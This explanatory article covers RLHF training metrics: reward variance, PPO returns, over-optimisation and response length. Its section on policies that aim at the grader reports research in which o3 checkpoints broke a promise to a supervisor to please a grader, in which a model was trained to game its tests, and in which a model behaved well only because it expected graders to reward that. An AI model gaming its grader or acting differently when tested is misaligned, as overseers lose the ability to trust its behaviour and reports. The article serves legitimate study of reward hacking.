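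Five of the reward models differed only in their training pairs. The share of prompts with pairs written by the policy was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback responses. A sixth, "squeezed" reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It ranked every pair correctly, but on those prompts it gave the responses nearly equal scores. For comparison, the team also trained directly on ArmoRM.

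They rescaled all the rewards to a pooled SD of 1, measured on ten responses to each of 500 prompts. Each variance below is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
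| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the others for the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. About halfway through the first pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward (the score used in training) and 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both gains, but this is weak evidence about accuracy in general because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to have low variance.

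Squeezed ArmoRM improved the ground-truth reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Training on a proxy could at first even raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. The proxies lost this lead with longer training, as their ground-truth gains levelled off sooner and could reverse through over-optimisation.

The team repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. Variance still went with the gain in proxy reward, but its link to the ground-truth gain was much weaker:

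| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance plus accuracy, and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, other fine-tuning data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, other ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, other reward scaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The 0.83 is thus the best result of five, and I would not expect it to hold elsewhere.

 

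A poor reward model can also produce high variance. Further runs used four public reward models to train six starting policies of one to three billion parameters. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score, but never the largest gain in ground-truth reward. With Pythia-2.8B, the gain in its own score was 0.583, against at most 0.384 for the others, while the gain in ground-truth reward was 0.094, against 0.131 to 0.167. It ranked only 64% of the policy's response pairs correctly, compared with 72% to 74% for the others, and much of what the policy learned to maximise was therefore error.

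These experiments are limited because each correlation uses only six reward models and the "truth" is itself a reward model. The correlations also describe an early stage of training, when speed matters most, and the policies were far smaller than current commercial models.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts instead of the reward model. They ranked prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by within-prompt reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each quarter. Models trained on the two high-variance quarters had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two low-variance quarters. They also found that the reward gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar entropy term stayed flat. Those terms therefore made up most of the update on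 low-variance prompts.

Reward variance that comes from luck does not help training. Wang and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a game where slippery ice can move the player in an unintended direction. Training only on high-variance prompts improved results when up to half of the movement was random, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100% randomness.

### What a falling SD can mean during a run

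If the within-prompt SD falls during a run, the policy's responses to each prompt are earning more similar scores. There are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

| Explanation | Typical mean reward | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery: nearly all responses are good | High | Quality on new prompts, judged by a separate scorer or a person |
| Saturation: the scorer cannot separate responses that still differ in quality | High | A stricter scorer on the same responses |
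| Collapse: the policy repeats a few patterns | Flat or falling, sometimes after a high | Diversity of the responses, and how much they depend on the prompt |
| Prompts too easy or too hard | Near the top or bottom of the scale | Success rate on each prompt |

A fall in the reward SD does not reliably give early warning of a collapse in training. *RAGEN* (2025), the predecessor of *RAGEN-2*, studied small Qwen models trained with PPO on simple games. In FrozenLake, the reward SD dropped sharply at step 40 and the mean reward collapsed at step 90, so the SD gave a useful warning. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, the SD reached its lowest point around step 70, but the mean reward did not peak until step 120. Stopping at the low point would have ended training before the model reached its best results. In Sokoban, the SD and the mean fell together near step 10, which left no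 time to react.

The easiest check is the success rate on each prompt. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` combines groups whose responses are all correct with groups whose responses are all wrong, so a developer has to count them separately to see whether the prompts have become too easy or were too hard from the start. Measuring the reward SD on a fixed set of prompts also helps, because a series of easier prompts can lower the SD even when the policy hasn't changed.

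One remedy for unsuitable prompts is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same and sample replacements, as a method called DAPO does. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this was the fastest way to improve on the hardest prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. If the software computes the SD after discarding those groups, the logged SD can stay high even when the policy has mastered most of its prompts.

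Collapse is harder to recognise. Entropy normally falls as a policy becomes more confident, so low entropy alone is weak evidence of collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward plateaus, and then returns to an earlier checkpoint. A policy that has mastered its prompts could show the same pattern, so it also matters whether the reward plateaued at a high or low level.

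Entropy can also miss a collapse. Wang and colleagues describe policies whose reasoning varied between attempts but was so generic that it would have suited any prompt. To detect this, they calculate how probable a piece of reasoning is after each prompt in the batch and check whether it is most probable after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would pass this check only 1.6% of the time. Across their runs, a related measure correlated at 0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so this check can supplement a direct test of quality but not replace it.

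Distinguishing mastery from saturation requires a second scorer. Suppose every program the policy writes passes its tests. If some of those programs fail a more thorough test suite, the original tests had saturated. If they all pass, and the policy does equally well on new problems, mastery is the better explanation.

A rising SD is no easier to interpret than a falling one. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can produce more mixed groups simply by failing more often. If its success rate falls from 95% to 50%, the share of groups of eight with mixed results rises from 34% to 99%. In their experiments on programming problems, gradually widening the choice of tokens during training raised the validation score by an estimated 1.8 percentage points compared with keeping it narrow, but the share of mixed groups did not clearly explain the gain.

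## PPO returns: how they are computed and what a rise means

The reward model gives one score to a whole response, but PPO has to determine which tokens to make more likely, so it estimates a return for each one. The logged mean of these returns usually rises when the policy gets better at earning reward, but several other changes in a run can raise it too.

### From one score to a return for every token

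In TRL's first PPO trainer, the reward for token t is:

rewardₜ = −β × [log p(tokenₜ) − log p_ref(tokenₜ)], plus the score if t is the last token

The difference in brackets is the log-ratio. It is positive when the policy gave the token a higher probability than the reference model would have, and this lowers the token's reward. It is negative when the policy gave the token a lower one, and this raises the reward slightly.

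The log-ratios should sum to a positive number over many sampled tokens. Hugging Face's code prints a warning if the average sum per response falls below −1, because wrong text-generation settings can cause this. The penalty then adds to the return, so a bug can raise the return.

The simplest return for a token is its own reward plus all later rewards. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and a score of 2.0, β is 0.05, and the log-ratio is 0.1 at every token. The penalty at each token is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

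| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Score | given | 2.0 |
| KL penalty | 100 × 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Penalised reward | 2.0 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Return at the first token | 2.0 − 100 × 0.005 | 1.5 |
| Return at the last token | 2.0 − 1 × 0.005 | 1.995 |
| Mean return over tokens | 2.0 − 50.5 × 0.005 | 1.75 |

The first token's return equals the penalised reward because it includes all 100 KL penalties. Each later token's return includes only the penalties from that token onward, so the mean return includes only about half of the total KL penalty.

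This can make the mean return misleading even about the quantity that RLHF maximises. Suppose that later in the run the same prompt gets a 100-token response with a score of 2.4, but the log-ratio has doubled to 0.2. The penalised reward falls from 1.5 to 1.4, while the mean return rises from 1.75 to about 1.9.

### The value model's share of the return

Sums of actual rewards are noisy, since one unlucky word late in a response can change the return of every token before it. PPO reduces the noise with the value model, which predicts the return at each token from the text so far. The trainer compares each prediction with the next one:

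δₜ = rewardₜ + γ × Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here Vₜ is the value model's prediction at token t, and V after the last token is zero. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, but TRL sets it to 1, which leaves them unchanged. A positive δ means that the result at this token was better than the value model predicted.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the δs from each token onwards, giving less weight to those further away:

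advantageₜ = δₜ + γλ × δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δₜ₊₂ + …

returnₜ = advantageₜ + Vₜ

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and TRL's default is 0.95. The table below shows the calculation for a three-token response with a score of 2 and no KL penalty.

| Token | Reward | V | δ | Return, λ = 1 | Return, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
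| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At λ = 1 the value model's predictions cancel, so every return is the sum of the actual rewards, however bad they are as predictions. The 100-token example above assumed this setting. At λ = 0.95 the low predictions pull the earlier returns down. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) explains that a high λ gives noisy but unbiased estimates, while a low λ gives less noisy estimates that are biased by the value model's errors.

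A λ of 0.95 sounds close to 1, but the errors build up over a long response. With γ = 1, the formulas above rearrange to:

returnₜ = rewardₜ + λ × returnₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) × Vₜ₊₁

For every token before the last, the return is 95% the next token's return and 5% the value model's prediction. The actual score therefore has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in the return of a token n places before the last, and the value model's predictions make up the rest. The score's weight is about one half at 14 places before the last token and below 1% at the first of 100 tokens. Averaged over all the tokens, it is 20% for a 100-token response and 5% for a 400-token one. If the value model overestimates every later return by one point, the mean return is 0.80 points too high for the shorter response and 0.95 points too high for the longer one.

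The value model improves during training because the trainer adjusts it to reduce the squared gap between its predictions and the returns. That improvement can look like progress by the policy. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and, like OpenAI, started the value model as a copy of the reward model. Their reward models learned to give a meaningful output only at the end-of-sequence token, and the outputs before it were almost always negative. In one response, the outputs ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last.

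Suppose a new value model predicts −5 throughout a 53-token response that then scores 0.65, again with no KL penalty. At λ = 0.95, the mean return is about −3.0. Once the value model has learned to predict 0.65, the mean return is 0.65, a rise of more than 3.5 points with no change in the policy.

The old trainer also logged `ppo/val/var_explained`, the share of the variance in returns that the value model explains. A low value is a reason to distrust the returns. When λ is below 1, a high value is weaker evidence that the returns are reliable, because they include the value model's predictions.

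### Whitening, rescaling and unfinished responses

Reward whitening rescales the per-token rewards before the trainer computes returns. Hugging Face's function subtracts the mean from each reward, divides the result by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. In the 100-token example, the mean reward per token is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If the batch held only this response, whitening would raise the last token's reward from 1.995 to 9.915 and lower all the others from −0.005 to −0.085. The rewards would still add up to 1.5, but the mean return would rise from 1.75 to 5.71.

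Whitening affects training as well as the logged values. In this example, it raises the penalty for an extra token from 0.005 to 0.085, while the reward scale grows only fivefold, so it penalizes length more heavily relative to the other rewards. That may be why Huang and colleagues got shorter summaries with whitening. A GPT judge preferred those summaries less often overall, but whitening made little difference between summaries of similar length. Whitening is off by default in TRL's current trainer.

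PPO trainers also whiten the advantages. This doesn't affect the logged return, because TRL's old trainer and verl, another open-source training library, both compute the return by adding advantage and value before whitening the advantages.

The old trainer also offered score normalisation, which subtracts a running average of past scores and divides by a running standard deviation. Each normalised score then shows only how the raw score compares with earlier scores in the same run. Returns can therefore level off while raw scores keep rising, and a developer can't compare returns from a run with normalisation to returns from a run without it.

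Responses that hit the length limit need separate treatment, because a reward model trained only at the end-of-sequence token has no defined score for a response without one. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which can give the policy an incentive not to finish a weak response. One of the SFT summaries they print has a score of −3.4, so a policy would score higher by leaving that summary unfinished. Hugging Face's current trainer has an option that avoids this incentive by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward model's score instead.

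The penalty also creates an easy early gain. If 40% of responses hit the limit at the start of training and each loses one point, a policy that learns to stop in time raises its mean score by 0.4. Readers benefit from finished summaries, but this gain doesn't show whether the summaries improved in any other way.

### Why long responses count for more

An average over tokens gives a long response more weight than a short one. For example, a batch might have two responses, one with 400 tokens and a score of 3, and the other with 100 tokens and a score of 1. This example ignores the KL penalty and sets γ = λ = 1.

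Mean by response: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.0

Mean by token: (400 × 3 + 100 × 1) / 500 = 2.6

If the first response grew to 900 tokens and still scored 3, the mean by token would be 2.8. If the long response had the low score and the short one the high score, the mean would be 1.4. Changes in length can therefore raise or lower the return even when every score stays the same.

TRL's source code confirms that the logged mean runs over tokens, but only within each mini-batch. Hugging Face's old trainer averages the return over the response tokens in a mini-batch, leaving out the prompt and the padding, and then averages the results over the mini-batches. With a mini-batch size of 128, Hugging Face's later default, one mini-batch holds the whole default batch, and the two responses above would give 2.6. An earlier version of the library set the mini-batch size to 1 by default. Each response is then its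 own mini-batch and gets equal weight, so the same two responses would give 2.0.

Upgrading the library could therefore have changed the logged return of an otherwise identical run. It would not have affected the mean score in this way, because the trainer averages that score over responses.

### What a rising return shows, and which returns can be compared

If none of these settings changed, the value model has settled, and response length and KL divergence are steady, a rising return shows that the optimiser is working and the policy's responses are earning more of this particular reward than before. This is a useful check because PPO runs often fail. A return that stays flat or falls from the start is a good reason to look for a bug or a bad learning rate.

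The size of the return means little outside its own run. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of the scores open, and adding ten to every score adds ten to every return at λ = 1. Huang and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They trained each size of reward model with four random seeds and scored the same validation data:

| Reward model | Mean score (average over four seeds) | SD of that mean across seeds |
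|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2.8B | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 6.9B | 4.8 | 1.5 |

Two 2.8B reward models that differ only in their seed could easily assign mean scores two points apart to the same responses. A return of 4 under one therefore does not show that a policy is better than another policy with a return of 2 under the other model. Differences in the scale of scores distort the comparison further, for the reasons given above for the SD.

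The penalty coefficient β also changes the return. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.05 in the 100-token example, the mean return would be 1.50 instead of 1.75 for the same text. Some trainers change β during a run to keep the KL divergence near a target. Under verl's rule, with a batch of 128 and a horizon of 10,000 (the setting for how slowly β adapts), β would grow by about 29% over 100 updates if the divergence stayed well above its target. Returns from the start and end of such a run aren't directly comparable because they are computed with different values of β.

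A developer can compare two policies more fairly by having both answer the same new prompts, scoring all the answers with one reward model, and reporting the mean score and the KL divergence separately. This comparison still favours a policy that was trained against that reward model, because the policy has had thousands of updates in which to learn to exploit the model's errors.

### When reward rises and quality falls

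Hugging Face's guide to the current PPO trainer calls the penalised reward the ultimate objective of RLHF training and adds a debugging tip: "If training works as intended, this metric should keep going up." This is sound advice for spotting a broken run. However, researchers have known for years that it fails as a guide to quality once the policy starts to exploit errors in the reward model.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As Razin and colleagues did later, they let one fixed reward model, the "gold" standard, stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, trained policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

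gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of preference data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, at a KL divergence e² ≈ 7.4 times that of the peak. The numbers below use a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen only to show the shape:

| KL divergence | Gold gain |
|---|---|
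| 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 60 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 0 |

Most of the policy's real improvement comes early in training, and its quality changes little near the peak, so a developer loses little by stopping somewhat too soon or too late. But continuing to train because the proxy score is still rising can undo all of the improvement.

Gao and colleagues found that a and b changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, which let them predict the gold score that a given proxy would reach. Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they over-optimised by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting the proxy,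 so this result weakens the case for trusting the penalised reward more than the raw score.

The experiment dates from 2022 and used another reward model as its gold standard, so its constants don't apply to human judgement or to current systems. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines *Direct Preference Optimization* and related methods, which train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It reports that the same formula fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

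A developer can't use the formula to predict where a new run will peak, because fitting a and b requires quality measurements that the log lacks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it, and that much of the later research has not examined how far a policy can safely move given the data its reward model learned from.

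Zheng and colleagues saw the same problem in an ordinary PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the higher-reward policies better. The policy had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores, and the distribution of its rewards grew a long tail. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses, and its text had lower perplexity, meaning that the model assigned high probability to its own words. Zheng and colleagues concluded that perplexity, response length and the KL divergence from the SFT model were more informative about training stability than the reward or the loss.

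Their reward models made mistakes that training could easily pass on to a policy. One test prompt was a request for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. People preferred a response that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently and wrongly described kleicha as a kind of porridge. A policy trained on such scores learns to favor confident inventions over questions.

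Zheng and colleagues tried many ways of stabilising the run, and only penalties on entropy or KL divergence kept it stable for long. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. A KL penalty can stop a policy from drifting far past the peak, much as ending the run early would, without making the policy any better at a given distance from the initial policy.

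In an extreme case reported by Huang and colleagues, two PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85. They had a higher penalised reward than the other runs of that size, but GPT rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

GPT-3.5's reliability as a judge is open to some doubt here, because the 1B reward models agreed with its preferences only about 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. A policy trained on such a reward model would probably score poorly with GPT-3.5 even without over-optimisation. But summaries without spaces are obviously bad, even without a judge, and the penalised reward did not reflect this fault.

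Reward and quality often rise together. In the same project, GPT preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But reward can also rise without an improvement in quality, so the reward curve alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Policies that aim at the grader

When a policy over-optimises, an outside judge can see that its responses have got worse. But a policy may also give good responses for a bad reason, which no reward statistic can reveal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have learned to work out what their grader wants and to provide it. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about the task, so both earn the same return.

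To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes between the copies to match what the grader supposedly rewards.

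They applied this to checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, one that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding evaluations, where the beliefs concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users and developers. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described users and developers as disagreeing, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

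The gap in the table is more informative than either percentage alone. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they all mentioned honesty. The percentages also describe models with implanted beliefs, so they don't show how often o3 would break a promise in normal use. This was not classic RLHF with a reward model trained on people's preferences, but Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include such a reward model. The PPO return would not distinguish a policy that tracks the reward model from one that tracks what users want.

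The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour further towards the grader's supposed preferences after it was trained to game its tests for reward. The average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### Measures from outside the training loop

To find out whether quality has risen, a developer needs a measure that the policy has not been trained to raise. For open-ended answers, the most direct such measure is human preference. Labellers compare responses from the new policy and the SFT model on prompts that neither was trained on, without knowing which model produced each response. Developers usually do this for a few checkpoints rather than after every update.

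When software can check the answers, evaluation should use different checks from those used as the reward, because the policy may have learned to exploit gaps in the reward checks.

A second scorer, such as another reward model or a language model acting as judge, takes little enough compute to run throughout training. But two scorers can make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same preference data, and a policy that exploits one may then score well on both. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful, and if the training reward rises while the second score falls, someone should read the responses.

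Developers should also use the outside measure to choose which checkpoint to keep. Hugging Face's old trainer had an option to upload the model whenever the mean score reached a new high. In a run that over-optimises, this keeps replacing better checkpoints with worse ones. Choosing by win rate on a fixed set of prompts avoids that, although with very many checkpoints the choice will partly reflect the judge's errors.

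Outside tests are less reliable when models recognise them. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users over its grader, which would have looked excellent on a test of reward-seeking, but the model explained in its reasoning that it did this because graders would reward it.

Developers also want to know before a run which reward model will produce the best policy. In 2024, Frick and colleagues built the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark to find out which tests of a reward model predict this. They measured reward models on human preferences and on answers with checkable correctness, using twelve metrics in twelve domains. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with several of the reward models, and members of the public voted on the resulting models' answers.

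Among the metrics based on human preferences, plain accuracy on pairs of responses best predicted the votes. Metrics of how well the reward model ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value. A reward model can evidently rank models correctly by their average quality and still be poor at picking the better of two answers, which is what training relies on it to do.

Frick and colleagues trained their models with Direct Preference Optimization, using pairs that each reward model had selected from a fixed set of responses. This gives a policy much less opportunity to find a reward model's errors than a long PPO run does, so accuracy may predict PPO results less well. Zheng and colleagues saw a sign of this. Their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a complete pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory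 results.

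## What average response length records

Average response length is the mean number of tokens per response, computed without the reward model. Several settings can change this number even when the policy's behavior stays the same, and the training algorithm can make responses longer or shorter without improving them.

### What the trainer counts

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. One tokeniser may treat "summarisation" as a single token while another splits it into three, so the same paragraph can have different token counts for two models. This affects only comparisons between models, because the tokeniser stays fixed within a run. Running all the responses through one tokeniser, or counting words instead, makes the lengths comparable.

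The prompt mix also affects average length within a run. If a policy writes 100 tokens for a factual question and 900 for a maths problem, a batch with a quarter maths problems and the rest factual questions averages 300 tokens, while an even split averages 500. As with the reward SD, measuring on a fixed set of prompts avoids this.

Some training methods also discard responses, and the logged average may cover only the ones that remain. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried a method from *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), sampling sixteen responses per prompt and training on the shortest eight. Early in training, the responses appeared shorter than the baseline's only because the code computed the average length after removing the eight longest. Later, the responses grew longer than the baseline's.

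Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and chat products often hide it. The policy generates both parts, so a count of generated tokens includes both. If a policy writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, doubling the length of the answer raises the total by only about 6%. Checking whether answers are getting wordier therefore requires counting their tokens separately. The length figures in Hugging Face's GRPO trainer exclude tokens that come from tools, such as search results, which the policy did not write.

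### Caps and runaway responses

A response ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token. If it never does, the software cuts the response off at a cap the developer has set, and the log records that cap as the response's length. If the software is configured with the wrong end-of-sequence token, every response runs to the cap, even when the policy produces the right one.

A few runaway responses are enough to make the mean misleading. Here are three batches of 100 responses:

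| Batch | Completed responses | Truncated responses | Mean | Median | Mean of completed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, cap of 4,096 | 95 of 300 tokens | 5 | 490 | 300 | 300 |
| Same policy, cap of 8,192 | 95 of 300 tokens | 5 | 695 | 300 | 300 |
| Later in training, cap of 4,096 | 100 of 450 tokens | 0 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

The mean length in the first batch is 490 tokens, although no response is close to that length. Doubling the cap raises the mean by 205 tokens with no change in the policy. By the third batch, the policy has learned to end its responses and its typical response is 50% longer than in the first batch, but the mean is lower.

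The share of truncated responses and the mean length of completed ones would make all this clear. TRL's GRPO trainer logs them as `completions/clipped_ratio` and `completions/mean_terminated_length`. Swift's documented metrics include the share truncated but no separate length for completed responses. If every truncated response has exactly the length of the cap, a developer can work it out:

mean of completed responses = (mean − share truncated × cap) / (1 − share truncated)

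For the first batch, this gives (490 − 0.05 × 4,096) / 0.95, or about 300. Neither library lists a median, so the developer has to compute it from the individual lengths.

The mean length of completed responses leaves out the longest responses, which are cut off at the cap. If a policy starts to write more and a third of its responses hit the cap, the mean covers only the shorter ones that finish, so it can stay flat or even fall. The median length of all responses doesn't have this problem as long as fewer than half of them reach the cap.

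A high share of truncated responses can mean that the cap is too low for the task or that the policy gets stuck and never finishes. Nohara and colleagues checked this by doubling the limit in their evaluations from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share truncated hardly changed, so most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Reading a few truncated responses is usually a faster way to tell which is happening.

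### Cost, repetition and collapse

Length is a good measure of the computing time needed to generate a response, because the policy generates one token at a time. It is also useful for spotting a training run that has gone wrong. In preliminary tests, Nohara and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time and updated the policy on 32 of them at a time. Response length and scores on two maths benchmarks began to fall. When they made only one update per batch of responses, length rose steadily and the scores did not fall.

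The clearest evidence that collapse can go in either direction comes from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, but instead of running tests on its programs, they rewarded it for being confident. They tried four measures of confidence. Two of these were self-certainty, which is high when the model's predictions are far from uniform, and token entropy, where lower entropy earns more reward. Responses started at about 7,300 tokens, with a cap of 8,192:

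| Reward | Responses per prompt | Final length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 16 | under 650 | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Token entropy | 12 | under 1,400 | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Token entropy | 16 | about 8,100 | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Token entropy, three passes over each batch | 16 | 8,174 | 15.8% | 8.3% |

Accuracy fell in all four runs, two of which ended with very short responses and two with responses of nearly the maximum length. The collapses into long responses would be easy to miss on a chart of mean length. A rise from 7,290 to 8,100 tokens is only 11%, but the cap is 8,192, so the average can be that high only if nearly every response is close to the limit.

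Jin and colleagues' account of which settings lead to which kind of collapse is inconsistent. In the main text, with sixteen responses per prompt, all four confidence rewards shorten responses to about 730–1,050 tokens by step 100. In the appendix, three of the four lengthen responses to the cap at the same setting. So I would not rely on the number of responses per prompt to predict whether responses will shorten or lengthen.

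Short responses can also be repetitive. In the runs described in the main text, the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 while the responses shrank. Developers who want to detect repetition should measure it directly, for instance by counting repeated phrases.

Training on real test results with GRPO produced neither kind of collapse. With sixteen responses per prompt, length stayed above 5,000 tokens and final accuracy was 15.4%. When Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch and adjusted the clipping, responses shortened to about 3,600 tokens, about half their original length, and accuracy ended at 17.7%, higher than in any run in the table. A large fall in length is therefore a reason to check accuracy, but accuracy may have risen.

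### How the training rule changes length

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses as reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. Many people took the growth in length as a sign of that improvement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in the formula for GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek had used. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

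(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ ρᵢₜ × (rᵢ − group mean) / (group SD)

Here G is the number of responses to the prompt, Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens and rᵢ is its reward. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the policy's current probability for token t divided by its probability when it generated the response. Every token in a response has the same advantage, and the factor 1/Lᵢ divides that advantage by the response's length.

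Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.005, and each token in the long one gets −0.0005. Training discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly, so the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. The effect is reversed for right answers, because shorter ones get stronger encouragement per token.

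Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. GRPO's update for a prompt with four right answers out of eight is 1.5 times as large as for one with seven, by Bay and Yearick's formula and other things being equal. Without the division, it would be 2.3 times as large. The division therefore changes how much the policy learns from each prompt, and it could indirectly affect average length if the prompts given extra weight call for longer answers.

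Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions:

(1/G) × Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ × (rᵢ − group mean)

In practice the code also divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, which treats all responses alike.

Liu and colleagues compared the two rules by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems with pass/fail rewards. Under both rules, length at first rose with the reward. GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On five maths benchmarks, the two rules produced similar accuracy, but wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. So some of GRPO's extra length did not improve accuracy, but the early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that the division by length was not the only cause of longer responses. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect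 of either.

The problem with GRPO also occurs in some PPO code. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, including TRL and verl. An RLHF run using one of those versions could change response length even if the reward model did not favor long or short answers.

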